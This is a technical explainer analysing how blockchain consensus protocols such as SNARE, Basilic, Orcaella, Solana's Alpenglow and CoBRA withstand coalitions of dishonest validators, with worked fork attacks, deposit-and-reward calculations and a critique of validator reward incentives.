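The literature describes participants who attack safety regardless of payoffs as either deceitful or alive-but-corrupt. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) defines a deceitful participant as one who sends conflicting messages to cause a disagreement and otherwise follows the protocol. Such a participant may keep trying even when the attempt is hopeless, whereas the alive-but-corrupt participants of Malkhi and colleagues attack only when they can succeed. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli consider the latter assumption unrealistic for blockchains because an attacker cannot predict whether the coalition is large enough.

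The difference between deceitful and alive-but-corrupt participants affects liveness but not safety. Neither kind can complete two quorums with 60 participants. But alive-but-corrupt participants behave like honest ones when they know they are too few to break safety, while deceitful participants may keep dividing the honest vote and prevent a decision. A protocol that survives a given number of deceitful participants therefore also survives the same number of alive-but-corrupt ones, but the reverse may not hold.

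*Basilic* expels persistent attackers during consensus. Participants compare the signed messages they receive, remove anyone who has signed conflicting ones, and continue with those who remain. In the example with 20 Byzantine and 40 deceitful participants, expelling the 40 leaves 61, the minimum a classical protocol needs to withstand 20 Byzantine ones. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh refer to this method, which the finalization round alone does not provide, when they argue that SNARE keeps making decisions despite attackers it catches.

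*Basilic* also shows that these numbers cannot be improved. Let d be the number of deceitful participants and b the number of benign ones, who may crash or send useless messages but never conflicting ones. Under partial synchrony, no protocol can guarantee both safety and liveness unless

n > 3t + d + 2b.

With 20 Byzantine, 40 deceitful and no benign participants, the right-hand side is 100, one less than n. A protocol that tolerated a 41st deceitful participant under the same conditions would contradict the theorem. To go beyond 60, SNARE has to assume that some coalition members respond to money.

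### Safe at 60 percent, stopped at 21 participants

The 60 percent figure is a limit on the size of a coalition, and it applies only to safety. The ledger still halts if 21 participants stay silent, so halting it takes about a third as many participants as forking it. In Solana's Alpenglow protocol, by contrast, 60 percent is the share of votes the protocol needs.

The finalization round does not reduce the number of silent participants that the ledger can survive, since the single-vote protocol before it also needs 81 votes. A quorum of 80 percent is easy to reach in normal operation, since participation in both Ethereum and Solana is around 99 percent or more, according to zkSecurity. But the ledger could stop if many participants failed for the same reason. For example, a single malfunction at an organisation with Lido's share of Ethereum would stop it.

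The guarantee also leaves less margin than the phrase "60 conspirators" suggests. Suppose 20 Byzantine participants stay silent while 40 rational and 41 honest ones want the ledger to run. The rational and honest participants together have exactly the 81 votes needed for a quorum. If one rational participant's machine crashes, the ledger stops until that machine comes back.

The rule that nobody may change a report creates another way to halt the ledger. A coalition of 21 can use the attack across two rounds to leave 20 honest participants with a predecision for A's payment and 60 with one for B's. B's payment then needs all 21 coalition reports to reach the quorum. If one member refuses, B's payment has only 80 reports, and the 20 honest participants on A's side cannot switch. Rational members who prefer agreement would supply their reports, but a single Byzantine member could block the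 decision.

*Orcaella* has the same problem. Customers who want extra safety wait for further votes, and honest participants cast the first of these only once per ledger position. With n = 101 and f = 20, this protects against 20 Byzantine and 40 alive-but-corrupt participants, the same total of 60. *Orcaella*'s designers, Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino, explicitly accept that a split among honest participants can halt these votes, and they provide a separate recovery procedure.

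### A shortcut in the pseudocode

SNARE's pseudocode is meant to avoid such a halt. A participant that receives conflicting certificates, each with 81 votes, can decide without waiting for 81 matching reports. It uses a deterministic rule to choose between the payments and decides the result. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh reason that everyone who applies the same rule to the same certificates will make the same choice.

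But another participant may already have decided without seeing both certificates. Suppose the coalition of 21 has carried out the attack across two rounds, so that Anna has a certificate for A's payment and the other 79 honest participants have one for B's. Suppose also that the rule is alphabetical order:

1. Clara, one of the 79, receives matching reports for B's payment from 60 honest participants and the 21 coalition members. Anna's report is still on its way. Clara has 81 matching reports and decides B's payment.
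2. Anna receives a certificate for B's payment, which conflicts with her own. She applies the rule, which selects A's payment, and decides it.

Both merchants hand over their goods, and the ledger has forked. The coalition had 21 members, fewer than the 61 that the structural theorem requires. A rule that favours B's payment would not help, since the coalition could submit the two payments in the opposite order. Anna and Clara are honest, and both followed the pseudocode.

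Choosing the payment with the most reports would not prevent the fork either. Suppose the coalition leaves 20 honest participants with A's payment and 60 with B's. Clara again receives 60 honest reports and 21 coalition reports for B's payment and decides on it. The attacker arranges for Anna's first 81 reports to come from the 20 honest participants on A's side, 40 of those on B's side and the 21 coalition members, who report A's payment to her. She decides on A's payment by 41 reports to 40, the same majority of one that defeated the timeout rule in the single-vote protocol.

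The structural theorem does not cover this path. Its proof correctly shows that two conflicting payments cannot both collect 81 reports. It then concludes that no two honest participants can decide different payments, which follows only if 81 matching reports are the only way to decide. But in the example, Clara decides by quorum and Anna by the rule for conflicting certificates. The game-theoretic theorem relies on the structural one, so it fails too. Twenty-one rational participants could profit from the fork, and in this version of SNARE they have no deposits to lose.

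Removing the shortcut restores the 60 percent bound. Anna would then keep waiting until she had 81 matching reports for one payment, as in the design by Neu and colleagues, which has no rule for resolving conflicts. However, a split among honest participants can again stop the ledger permanently.

*Orcaella* describes a recovery procedure that lets participants resume safely after conflicting certificates appear in the earlier stage. Once 81 participants have cast matching extra votes, the participants vote again to confirm that they have seen those votes. A customer waits for 81 confirmations. Even if 60 participants are dishonest, at least 21 of the confirmations come from honest participants, who keep the proof. When conflicting certificates appear, all participants stop and share the proofs they hold. At most one payment at each position can have 81 extra votes, so the participants can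 safely build on the longest history that has them.

For this to work, all honest participants must end up with the same set of proofs. *Orcaella* therefore uses a broadcast protocol such as Dolev–Strong, which needs a synchronous network and takes 61 rounds with 60 dishonest participants. Unless the operator expels the participants who caused the conflict, they stay on the committee and can attack again as soon as the ledger resumes.

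## From 60 to 80 percent: SNARE with deposits and rewards

A coalition of 61 of the 101 participants can complete two quorums of 81 in SNARE's finalization round. The voting rule then no longer prevents a double spend, and safety depends on what the members stand to gain and lose. For coalitions this large, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh bring back TRAP's deposits and rewards. They prove a limit of 74 participants for a version that picks one winner among the baiters by lottery, and sketch a version without the lottery that might reach 80.

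An operator has to choose in advance between the simple finalization round and TRAP's commit-and-reveal stage. The finalization round needs no deposits and stops coalitions of up to 60. To deter larger ones, the operator uses the commit-and-reveal stage, now with a quorum of 81, and every participant locks up a deposit. The protocol still allows at most 20 Byzantine participants, so any coalition large enough to fork the ledger has at least 41 rational members, who may respond to money.

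### The price of betrayal

Suppose 20 Byzantine and 45 rational participants form a coalition of 65 and try to steal 10 million dollars. They show merchant A's payment to 18 of the 36 honest participants and merchant B's payment to the other 18. Each payment then needs 63 votes from the coalition to reach the quorum of 81, so the coalition has two members to spare. If three members withhold their support, each payment gets 18 + 62 = 80 votes, one too few.

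The general count works as in TRAP. If m members withhold their support, the fork is still possible when

(101 − C) + 2(C − m) ≥ 162.

This simplifies to m ≤ (C − 61)/2. The smallest number of baiters that stops the fork is therefore

m = ⌊(C − 61)/2⌋ + 1.

The reward is larger than in TRAP because the two quorums share more members. At least 61 participants must have signed for both sides. One baiter wins the draw and keeps its deposit L, which leaves at least 60 deposits to pay for the reward:

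R = 60L.

As in TRAP, rational participants cannot profit by staging a conspiracy and exposing it themselves. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh write that such a coalition always loses money, but it neither gains nor loses any if the proofs expose only 61 members.

A member who knows that m − 1 others will bait again compares the draw with its share of the loot, G/k. With a reward of 60 deposits, baiting is the better choice when

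L/G > m / (k(61 − m)).

For the coalition of 65, the right-hand side is 3/(45 × 58), or 0.115 percent. Each participant must deposit about 11,500 dollars, for a total of about 1.2 million dollars across all 101. Each rational member's share of the loot would be 222,000 dollars, so a protocol that used only slashing would need deposits about 19 times as large, even if confiscation were certain.

TRAP needed 0.71 percent to deter 45 conspirators out of 100. The larger reward, 60 deposits instead of 33, explains only part of the difference. The coalition of 65 is also closer to the smallest size that can fork, so three baiters are enough instead of six, and it has to divide the loot among 45 rational members instead of 30.

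The table assumes 20 Byzantine members, which is the most expensive case because it leaves the fewest rational members to share the loot.

| Coalition | Rational members | Baiters needed | Deposit must exceed | Each deposit if G = $10 million | All 101 deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 41 | 1 | 0.04% of G | $4,100 | $0.4 million |
| 65 | 45 | 3 | 0.11% of G | $11,500 | $1.2 million |
| 70 | 50 | 5 | 0.18% of G | $17,900 | $1.8 million |
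| 71 | 51 | 6 | 0.43% of G | $42,800 | $4.3 million |
| 73 | 53 | 7 | 0.49% of G | $48,900 | $4.9 million |
| 74 | 54 | 7 | 0.48% of G | $48,000 | $4.8 million |

Coalitions of 61 to 70 members can create two branches and spend each coin twice, but deposits of less than 0.2 percent of G deter them. By the branch formula, 71 members can create three branches, which lets them spend each coin three times and gain 2G. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh therefore double the required deposit, which stays below 0.5 percent of G up to 74 members. A designer who wants to cover the whole range has to plan for 73 members rather than 74, because both coalitions require seven baiters but the smaller one splits the loot among fewer people.

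The doubling is more cautious than the proof requires. The deposit condition concerns a member who knows that m − 1 others will bait. In a coalition of 71, m − 1 is five, which leaves 66 loyal members, so each branch needs 15 honest votes. The 30 honest participants can supply only two branches, so the fork would bring in G, and half the deposit would be enough. The same holds for coalitions of 72 to 74.

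### The vote that sets the limit at 74

Once the participants have the proofs of fraud, they exclude the 61 culprits, and the remaining 40 vote on who wins the reward. This is an ordinary consensus problem, which the 40 can solve only if fewer than a third of them belong to the coalition. They can therefore solve it when the coalition started with 74 members, because 13 are left after the exclusion, but not when it started with 75, because 14 are left.

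With 13 coalition members left, the vote can use a quorum of 27. The 27 honest participants can reach it without help, and any two quorums share at least 14 participants, so the coalition cannot produce two winners. With 14 left, only 26 honest participants remain, so the coalition can block the vote by staying silent. Lowering the quorum to 26 doesn't help, because two quorums might share only 12 participants, and the coalition could produce two winners by voting for both. For large networks, the same calculation gives a limit of 11/15, or about 73 percent.

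Some of the published theorems also require fewer than 14 Byzantine participants, which would rule out the example with 20. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh explain elsewhere in the paper that this condition is redundant, because at most 13 coalition members, Byzantine or not, can take part in the vote.

A coalition of 75 is hardest to handle when it steals less than it could. It is large enough to create four branches, which would need 4 × 81 = 324 votes. The 26 honest participants can supply at most 26, so the coalition must supply at least 298 of its 300 possible votes. Every member then has to vote on at least two branches, which exposes all 75 and lets the honest participants settle the matter by themselves. If the coalition creates only two branches, each branch can have 13 honest votes, 61 votes from members who sign for both branches, and 7 from members who sign only once. The 14 members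 who sign only once leave no evidence and can disrupt the vote on the reward.

The calculation also requires the participants to compare the signed commitments from both sides before they vote. Conflicting predecisions can come from different rounds, as in the attack on single-vote protocols, and may then expose only 21 of the coalition's 65 members. If the participants excluded only those 21, the other 44 would make up more than half of the 80 voters.

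### Extending TRAP from one half to five ninths

The same vote sets a limit in TRAP, where excluding proven fraudsters also leaves a smaller committee to choose the winner. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli calculated that this vote works when n > 9(k + t)/5, which allows coalitions smaller than 5n/9. This limit had no effect because their other conditions, n > 2(k + t) and n > 3k/2 + 3t, were stricter.

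Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh argue that neither of those conditions is necessary, which leaves

n > max(3t, 9(k + t)/5).

With 100 participants, the largest coalition rises from 49 to 55. Excluding 34 culprits leaves a coalition of 55 with 21 members, just under a third of the remaining 66 participants. A coalition of 56 would have 22 left, exactly a third.

The condition n > 2(k + t) prevented late claimants from gathering enough lists of commitments to qualify for the reward. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh stop counting lists from proven fraudsters, so a conspirator can no longer use accomplices' lists to support a late claim. In SNARE, a claim needs 21 valid lists, but at most 13 coalition members remain to supply false ones. A baiter also waits for 81 lists before revealing its key, so at most 20 honest lists can arrive afterwards. However, the proof treats false lists and late lists separately,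 so it does not rule out a late claim supported by 20 late lists and one false one.

The other condition, n > 3k/2 + 3t, ensured that enough rational members took part on both sides of the fork for their commitments to reach all the honest participants. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh reply that encrypted commitments all look alike, so a coalition that needs its members on both sides cannot hold back only the baiters' commitments. This argument works for SNARE because at least 61 members must take part on both sides. At most 20 of them are Byzantine, so at least 41 are rational, and no more than seven have to bait.

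The argument is weaker for TRAP, where only 34 members have to be on both sides. Suppose a coalition of 55 has 33 Byzantine and 22 rational members. It can put all 33 Byzantine members on both sides, add one rational member, and keep the other 21 on a single side. Eleven members have to bait to stop this fork, but members on a single side may get their commitments to only 22 or 23 honest participants, and a claim needs 34 lists. If the coalition had at most 23 Byzantine members, it would have to place at least 11 rational members on both sides. The five-ninths limit therefore seems sound for coalitions with few Byzantine members, but the older condition still matters for those with many.

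### A fixed reward for every baiter

To get past 74 members, SNARE has to do without the vote. The vote mainly serves to choose the winner of the reward, and Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh propose instead to pay the same fixed amount to everyone who baits in time. Each participant can then check a claim and forward it without knowing how many others baited. To choose between the two payments, participants either all apply the same fixed rule or merge the conflicting blocks, as in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities*.

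The remaining limit arises because a baiter needs its commitment to appear on 21 lists. Only honest participants are sure to list it, so at least 21 participants must be honest, which allows a coalition of up to 80.

The proposed deposit condition is

L/G > (a − 1)/61,

where a is the number of branches that the coalition can create. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh do not derive the formula in detail, but they explain that the slashed deposits have to cover the case in which every rational member baits. To compete with the loot, each reward must be worth at least (a − 1)G/k. The rewards for all k rational members then add up to (a − 1)G, and 61 slashed deposits have to pay for them.

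With two branches, the deposit comes to 1.6 percent of G. Each participant would lock up about 164,000 dollars to protect 10 million, and the 101 deposits would add up to 16.6 million, more than the amount at risk. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh estimate that the fixed reward needs deposits roughly 7 to 15 times as large as the draw does. This fits coalitions of 65 to 74, but the purpose of the change is to deter larger ones, which can create many more branches:

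| Coalition | Most branches possible | Deposit must exceed | Each deposit if G = $10 million | All 101 deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 | 1.6% of G | $164,000 | $17 million |
| 74 | 3 | 3.3% of G | $328,000 | $33 million |
| 76 | 5 | 6.6% of G | $656,000 | $66 million |
| 80 | 21 | 33% of G | $3.3 million | $331 million |

Even these deposits may be too small, because the formula does not account for whether baiters lose their own deposits. Suppose a coalition of 61 has 41 rational members, each of whom would get 244,000 dollars from the fork. With deposits of 164,000 dollars, slashing all 61 would raise enough to pay 41 rewards of 244,000. But if baiters lose their deposits too, a lone baiter gains only 80,000 dollars and would do better to stay loyal to the coalition. If baiters keep their deposits and all 41 bait, the 20 Byzantine deposits provide only 3.3 million dollars toward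 10 million in rewards. Those 20 deposits would have to be 500,000 dollars each to pay every reward. If the coalition had no Byzantine members, no deposit would be large enough, because the rewards could come only from the baiters' own deposits.

Dividing the slashed money equally among the baiters, as in STAKE, would avoid this problem. A baiter's expected payoff would be the same as in the draw, so the smaller deposits would be enough. But the participants would have to agree on how many baiters there were, which would again require a vote.

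The vote also helps to prevent a fork that the fixed rule can allow. Suppose three members of the coalition of 65 bait, but the coalition divides the honest participants into groups of 19 and 17. The larger group has 19 + 62 = 81 votes and decides on A's payment before any proofs arrive. When the smaller group receives the proofs, the fixed rule may select B's payment. If there is a vote, the 17 and the four remaining coalition members have only 21 of the 27 votes they need, so they must hear from someone in the larger group, who can report the earlier decision. Without a vote, they can settle on B's payment by themselves, and the ledger forks. The shortcut in SNARE's simple finalization round has the same weakness. Merging the two blocks would keep both payments, but somebody would have to cover the coin that the thief spent twice.

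Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh leave a full treatment of the fixed reward to future work. They also note that with three or more branches, some honest participants may not learn of the fork in a single run. They suggest expelling the proven fraudsters and running the protocol again, as *ZLB* does until too few fraudsters remain to cause a disagreement. The large quorum should speed this up. If 61 members of a coalition of 80 are expelled, 19 remain among 40 participants. With a new quorum of 32, the coalition would need 24 members to fork the finalization round again. It could still halt the ledger, because nine silent participants are enough.

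The paper mentions two other ways to reach 80 while keeping a single winner. The participants could use a form of consensus that allows temporary disagreement about who receives the reward, which works if fewer than half of the remaining 40 belong to the coalition. Or they could ask a trusted third party to hold the money whenever they detect a conflict, although this would reintroduce the kind of central authority a blockchain is supposed to replace.

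### Why the limit cannot exceed 80 participants

A coalition of 80 needs at least one honest vote on every branch, so it cannot create a branch that no honest participant has seen, although it can deceive the participant who casts that vote.

With 81 members, the coalition is a quorum by itself. It can sign a block that pays merchant A, another that pays merchant B, and as many more as it likes, and show each merchant 81 valid signatures. The 20 honest participants don't have to vote for these blocks or even know they exist. Because the number of branches is unlimited, so is (a − 1)G, and no finite deposit is sure to exceed what the coalition can steal.

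The protocol also can no longer guarantee a reward for betrayal, because a baiter needs 21 lists and only 20 honest participants remain to provide them. Betrayal might still break up the coalition. If one of the 81 refused to sign, the other 80 would need honest votes again.

The quorum size determines the limit, so changing the rewards cannot raise it. Only a larger quorum could, but it would make the ledger easier to halt.

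### A best response that depends on other baiters

Below this limit, deposits protect the ledger only if enough members bait. As in TRAP, the proof applies only to a member who knows that m − 1 others will bait. In coalitions of 61 or 62 members, m is 1, so the result does not depend on what anyone else does. In coalitions of 63 or more, a single baiter cannot stop the fork.

For the coalition of 65, each deposit is 11,500 dollars, and the winner of the draw receives 690,000 dollars. A baiter who fails to stop the fork gets nothing, as in Srivastava and Gujar's analysis of TRAP.

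| Other members who bait | Payoff for staying loyal | Expected payoff for baiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $222,200 | $0 |
| 2 | $222,200 | $222,300 |
| 3 | −$11,500 | $163,900 |
| 44 | −$11,500 | $4,100 |

If all 45 rational members stay loyal, none of them gains by baiting alone, so theft is an equilibrium here too. It also pays them far more than the equilibrium in which everyone baits. SNARE's guarantee for coalitions of 63 to 74 therefore depends on the members expecting one another to bait.

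Suppose a member believes that each of the other 44 will bait with the same probability, independently of the rest. Baiting then has the higher expected payoff if that probability is above about 5.5 percent. If the deposits were ten times as large, the reward would grow with them, and a probability of about 1.2 percent would be enough. The 101 deposits would then total 11.6 million dollars, more than the 10 million at stake. Strangers might well doubt one another this much, but members who have worked together for years, or who all answer to one company, might not.

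A coalition can also make its members' loyalty more credible. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes an agreement in which every member posts a separate deposit and loses it if anyone in the coalition is slashed. If this deposit is at least as large as the rewards a member could collect for betrayal, betraying the coalition yields no net gain. In the coalition of 65, each member would have to deposit 690,000 dollars, about three times a rational member's share of the loot, but would get it back if nobody betrayed the coalition.

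## Solana's Alpenglow: 80 and 60 percent as vote thresholds

SNARE is still a work in progress, but Alpenglow, one of the fast protocols that Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh want to extend with it, is already in use on Solana, a large public blockchain for payments and trading with its own currency, SOL. Solana switched to Alpenglow in October 2026. Alpenglow makes a block final after one round of voting with 80 percent of the votes, or after two rounds with 60 percent each. SNARE uses the same two numbers, but its 60 percent is the size of a coalition that cannot fork the ledger, whereas Alpenglow's is the support a block needs. A coalition of 20 percent can cause a fork in Alpenglow.

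### From proposal to live network

Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer of Anza, a company that develops Solana's software, announced the design in *Alpenglow* (2025), along with a white paper. Solana's validators, the network's voting participants, approved the change in September 2025. According to Blockworks' *Solana governance passes Alpenglow consensus upgrade*, 98.94 percent voted in favor, and 52 percent of the network's stake took part.

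Solana's main network switched to the new protocol on October 21, 2026, according to the Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026). Only the voting component, Votor, is live. Rotor, a new method for spreading block data, has no release date, so Solana still uses its older method, Turbine. Of the 654 validators, 446 signed the certificate for the last block under the old rules, and the handover took about 0.9 seconds. Payments used to become final after 12.8 seconds. The target is now about 150 milliseconds, but the expected time depends on where the validators are.

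All validators had to run software built on Agave because the migration did not support Firedancer, the main alternative. A bug in the shared code could therefore affect every validator at once, and no voting threshold protects against that.

### One round or two

A validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, the coins that its owner and supporters have committed to it. The examples below divide the total stake into 100 units. Time runs in slots of 200 milliseconds, and in each slot one validator, the leader, may propose a block. Voting then works as follows:

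1. Each validator casts one first-round vote. It votes to notarize the block if a valid one arrives in time, and otherwise votes to skip the slot.
2. If 80 units vote to notarize the same block, the block is final.
3. If at least 60 units vote to notarize it, validators cast a second vote to finalize it. The block is final once 60 units have done so.
4. If 60 units vote to skip, the slot stays empty.
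5. If the votes split and no option reaches 60, validators may add a fallback vote for another option once the rules consider this safe.

Both routes to finality run at the same time. Validators holding 60 percent of the stake can sometimes complete two rounds before validators holding 80 percent complete one, if the smaller group is closer together.

*SIMD-0326*, the formal proposal by Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer, claims "20+20" resilience, meaning that the ledger keeps running with up to 20 percent of stake adversarial and another 20 percent unresponsive. If both groups stay silent, the remaining 60 percent can still finalize blocks in two rounds. The claim does not cover 40 percent malicious stake, because a malicious validator can vote for two blocks, while an offline one only fails to vote.

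A classical protocol withstands almost 33 percent malicious stake. *Odontoceti* (2025), a paper on another fast protocol, quotes the white paper's reason for accepting less: "attacking one or two nodes is not the same as attacking thousands". But an attacker needs stake, not a large number of machines. When rogerANZA (2025) posted *SIMD-0326* for review on GitHub, one reviewer counted nine validators, run by eight operators, that together held 20 percent of the stake. Reaching a third took 22 validators. Wattenhofer later wrote in the forum discussion of *SIMD-0326* that the ideal for security and performance would be 30 to 50 validators with 1 to 5 percent of the stake each, which means that four validators with 5 percent each would hold 20 percent.

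### Which overlap limits safety

The overlap rule gives a different result for each pair of thresholds:

| Two sets of votes | Stake in both |
|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 60 |
| 80 and 60 | 40 |
| 60 and 60 | 20 |

To finalize two conflicting blocks, a coalition needs as many units as the smallest overlap, which is 20. Suppose a coalition with 20 units includes the leader of a slot. The leader signs one block that pays merchant A and another that pays merchant B, and shows each to a different group of honest validators with 40 units. The coalition votes for both blocks, which gives each 60 units in the first round. If the coalition delays messages between the two honest groups, each block also gets 60 units in the second round, and both become final.

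The Solana Foundation states that two blocks can never both reach 60 percent in the same slot, because that would take 120 percent of the stake. This reasoning holds only if nobody votes twice. Here the coalition's 20 units count toward both blocks and supply the extra 20 percent. A coalition of 19 fails, because the 81 honest units can split no more evenly than 40 and 41, which leaves one block with 59.

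Fallback votes weaken the protection that the overlap of 40 seems to give blocks that become final in one round. Suppose 60 honest units and a coalition of 20 vote to notarize a block, but only one honest validator, Anna, sees all 80 votes and accepts the block as final. The other 20 honest units received the block too late and voted to skip. The coalition now sends skip votes to everyone else, who then see 40 units voting to skip. That is enough for honest validators to add fallback votes to skip, so the slot ends up empty for everyone but Anna.

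In the GitHub review, Ashwin Sekar of Anza worked through a case where this attack narrowly fails. Malicious validators hold 19.99 percent of the stake, honest validators with 60.01 percent vote for the block, and honest validators with 20 percent vote to skip it. The skip votes reach only 39.99 percent, so honest validators add no fallback votes and the block stays final.

The 60 percent overlap prevents two rival blocks in the same slot from both becoming final in one round. It does not raise the overall limit, because a coalition of 20 percent can use either of the other attacks.

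Compared with SNARE, Alpenglow makes the opposite trade between forks and halts. A 60 percent quorum is easier to reach when validators are offline, but also easier for a coalition to reach twice:

| | Alpenglow | SNARE's finalization round |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of 80 percent | votes needed to finalize in one round | votes needed to decide |
| Meaning of 60 percent | votes needed in each of two rounds | largest coalition that cannot fork |
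| Coalition that cannot fork | below 20 percent | up to about 60 percent |
| Silent stake that the ledger survives | 40 percent | about 20 percent |

Other fast protocols with 20 percent tolerance differ mainly in whether they have a second route. ChonkyBFT and *Minimmit* (2025) always need 80 percent to finalize a block, so they stop finalizing when more than 20 percent of participants are silent. Kudzu has the same two routes as Alpenglow but lets the designer choose how many failures, p, the fast one must survive. To tolerate f Byzantine participants, it needs n ≥ 3f + 2p + 1 participants in total. With 100 participants, p = 6 allows 29 Byzantine participants, but a block then needs 94 votes to become final in one round. ChonkyBFT and *Minimmit* have no slower route, and Alpenglow's tolerates more silent participants than its fast route but no more malicious ones. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh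 nevertheless describe all four protocols as falling back to a slower route that resembles a classical protocol.

### Adding SNARE's extra round

SNARE's finalization round could in principle run on top of Alpenglow if each validator treated a final block as a predecision and then reported it. A merchant who waited for reports from 80 units would be safe against coalitions of less than 60 units.

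Each report would have to cover the ledger's whole history up to that block. In the attack on Anna, the others have an empty slot where she has a block, so she has no rival block there to reject. She would instead have to refuse to report any later block whose history leaves hers out. The permanent lock that Neu and colleagues designed for classical protocols works this way.

According to *Odontoceti*, over 80 percent of Solana's stake is within 100 milliseconds of Zurich, so the extra message delay for a merchant there would probably be 100 milliseconds or less. That is short, but it could add more than half to the 150 milliseconds that Alpenglow aims for.

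The larger cost appears when many validators are offline. If 25 units are offline, Alpenglow still finalizes blocks in two rounds, because 75 units remain. But the merchant can collect at most 75 reports and has to wait until validators with at least 5 more units return. Once they do, a report on the latest block also confirms all the earlier ones. A smaller quorum for the reports would make such waits rarer, but would protect against fewer conspirators:

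| Reports a merchant waits for | Smallest coalition that can fork | Offline stake it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 |

Different merchants could choose different rows. But a merchant that waited for 80 reports would give up the second half of the "20+20" claim, because its payments would stop if more than 20 units of stake were silent, whether malicious or not.

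The extra round would also leave Alpenglow itself open to forks. In the two-block attack, each merchant could collect reports from 40 honest units and 20 coalition units, short of the required 80, so both would keep their goods. But honest validators cannot change their reports, so the operators would have to repair the ledger before either payment could go through.

### Rewards for voting

Alpenglow's speed and liveness depend on what validators want, but its safety does not, as long as adversarial validators hold less than 20 percent of the stake. Under the proposal, a validator earns a reward in proportion to its stake for its first-round vote in each slot, but nothing for second-round or fallback votes. Eight slots later, the leader posts combined records of the votes and earns a reward for doing so. The set of validators is fixed for a period called an epoch, and a validator that earns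 nothing over an epoch is removed from the set.

A vote to skip pays as much as a vote to notarize. One forum user pointed out that a validator could therefore vote to skip every slot and collect full rewards without checking any blocks. Wattenhofer confirmed this in the discussion of *SIMD-0326* but argued that nobody would change their software for no gain. He also said that such votes would be easy to notice and that the developers would take countermeasures if necessary.

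In the same *SIMD-0326* debate, Wattenhofer called honest voting a Nash equilibrium. That holds if checking blocks is free, since an honest validator and one that always votes to skip earn the same. Several validator operators replied that checking takes computing power, so always voting to skip is slightly more profitable. This is the verifier's dilemma again, except that the validator doesn't have to guess whether the block is valid.

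Validators that always skip don't make a fork easier, because they vote only once. They act more like offline validators. If they hold 25 percent of the stake, no block can reach 80 percent, so every block needs two rounds. If they hold 41 percent, no block can reach 60 percent, and the ledger stops. Rewards would then stop too, because they depend on voting records that leaders post in blocks, but a single validator would rarely expect its own vote to prevent this.

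The operators based their doubts on experience with Solana's earlier protocol. One recalled that validators with about a third of the stake used to vote two or three slots late, because slow machines earned them as much as fast ones. Another was fairly sure that some validators had copied the votes of a well-run machine instead of checking blocks themselves. This operator also believed that one group behind many apparently separate validators controlled as much as 10 percent of the stake. If so, that group has half the stake needed to fork Alpenglow. These are unmeasured impressions, but they concern behavior that the reward scheme does not discourage.

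Chorus One's *Distilling Information from Alpenglow Consensus* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It warns that participants could easily game the reward mechanism without proper constraints, and that random variation in rewards could affect small and large validators differently. Chorus One runs validators, so it has a financial interest in how Solana pays them, but its representative on the forum supported the upgrade. He added that validators on Solana and Ethereum already play timing games because the rewards far exceed the risks. In a timing game, a leader delays its block to earn more from it, which he thinks is possible under any consensus protocol.

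Wattenhofer's defense was that stricter rewards create their own problems. If validators were rewarded only for votes that agreed with the majority, they would wait to see how others voted, as they did under the old protocol. Penalties for slow voting would fall on validators in South America, Africa and Oceania, and over time would push everyone into the same few data centers, where a single failure could stop the network.

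### A fee but no slashing

Validators also pay a fee to take part, and the network burns it. The Solana Foundation puts the fee at 0.8 SOL per epoch, while the original proposal set it at 1.6 SOL. Each figure was about 80 percent of what validators were then paying to submit votes under the old protocol. Wattenhofer wanted the fee because he feared that 10,000 new validators might join if participation were free.

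Unlike the deposits in TRAP and SNARE, this fee does not make a fork less attractive, because honest and dishonest validators pay the same amount and neither gets it back. A validator's stake could serve as a deposit only if the protocol could confiscate it. In the 2025 review, rogerANZA wrote that voting both to notarize and to skip would be a slashable offense "if we had slashing". Since Solana had none, the developers might instead withhold the rewards for such votes.

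A coalition of 20 percent that double-votes would leave signed evidence but face no automatic penalty. Helius, a Solana infrastructure company, describes the alternative as social slashing, in which honest operators agree after an attack to restart the network and remove the offenders' stake. Helius adds that Solana has never slashed a validator.

A leader can also sign two conflicting blocks for one slot without intending to steal. According to the Solana Foundation, every case on the main network so far has been an accident that happened when an operator's main machine and its backup were both running. An automatic penalty would have to treat such accidents more leniently than a coordinated attack.

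Sekar's earlier slashing proposal made the penalty grow with the amount of stake involved. Blockworks' *Solana staking may become riskier as Anza proposes slashing* reports that a violation involving 5 percent of the stake would cost the offenders 1 percent of theirs, and one involving 33 percent would cost them all of it. Under Alpenglow, the penalty would have to rise faster, since a coalition with 20 percent of the stake can fork the ledger.

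## CoBRA: limits when the possible gain exceeds the stake

TRAP and SNARE set deposits as a percentage of G, the most a coalition can take by forking the ledger. A designer can use that percentage only if they know G in advance. In *CoBRA*, Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias, Neiheiser and Stefo work out how large a coalition a ledger can withstand when nobody knows G. They then design a protocol that limits G by capping the value of payments that can become final within a short time.

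### Merchants who see only certificates

In this model, participants make one decision after another, as in a blockchain. Each of the n participants locks up the same stake, D, and an owner with ten times as much money can run ten participants. Merchants don't follow the voting or talk to one another. A merchant checks whether it has been paid by asking a few participants, and accepts any answer that comes with a certificate, meaning a quorum of signatures.

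Rational participants care only about money on the ledger: rewards, bribes and stolen coins, minus any stake they lose. They break the rules only if doing so pays strictly more than following them, and they ignore promises that the ledger cannot enforce. Anyone with a motive outside the ledger, such as a bet against the currency, counts as Byzantine. Byzantine participants start with no coins except their stake, so they can pay bribes only out of rewards they have earned.

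A rational participant may own far more than it has locked up. Suppose D is 100,000 dollars and a coalition member has another million to spend. If it pays the same million to merchant A on one branch and to merchant B on the other, it gains a million and loses at most 100,000.

### Stake that leaves before the proof arrives

The first theorem concerns partial synchrony. No protocol that decides by quorum can keep the ledger both safe and running if

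t ≥ ⌈h/2⌉.

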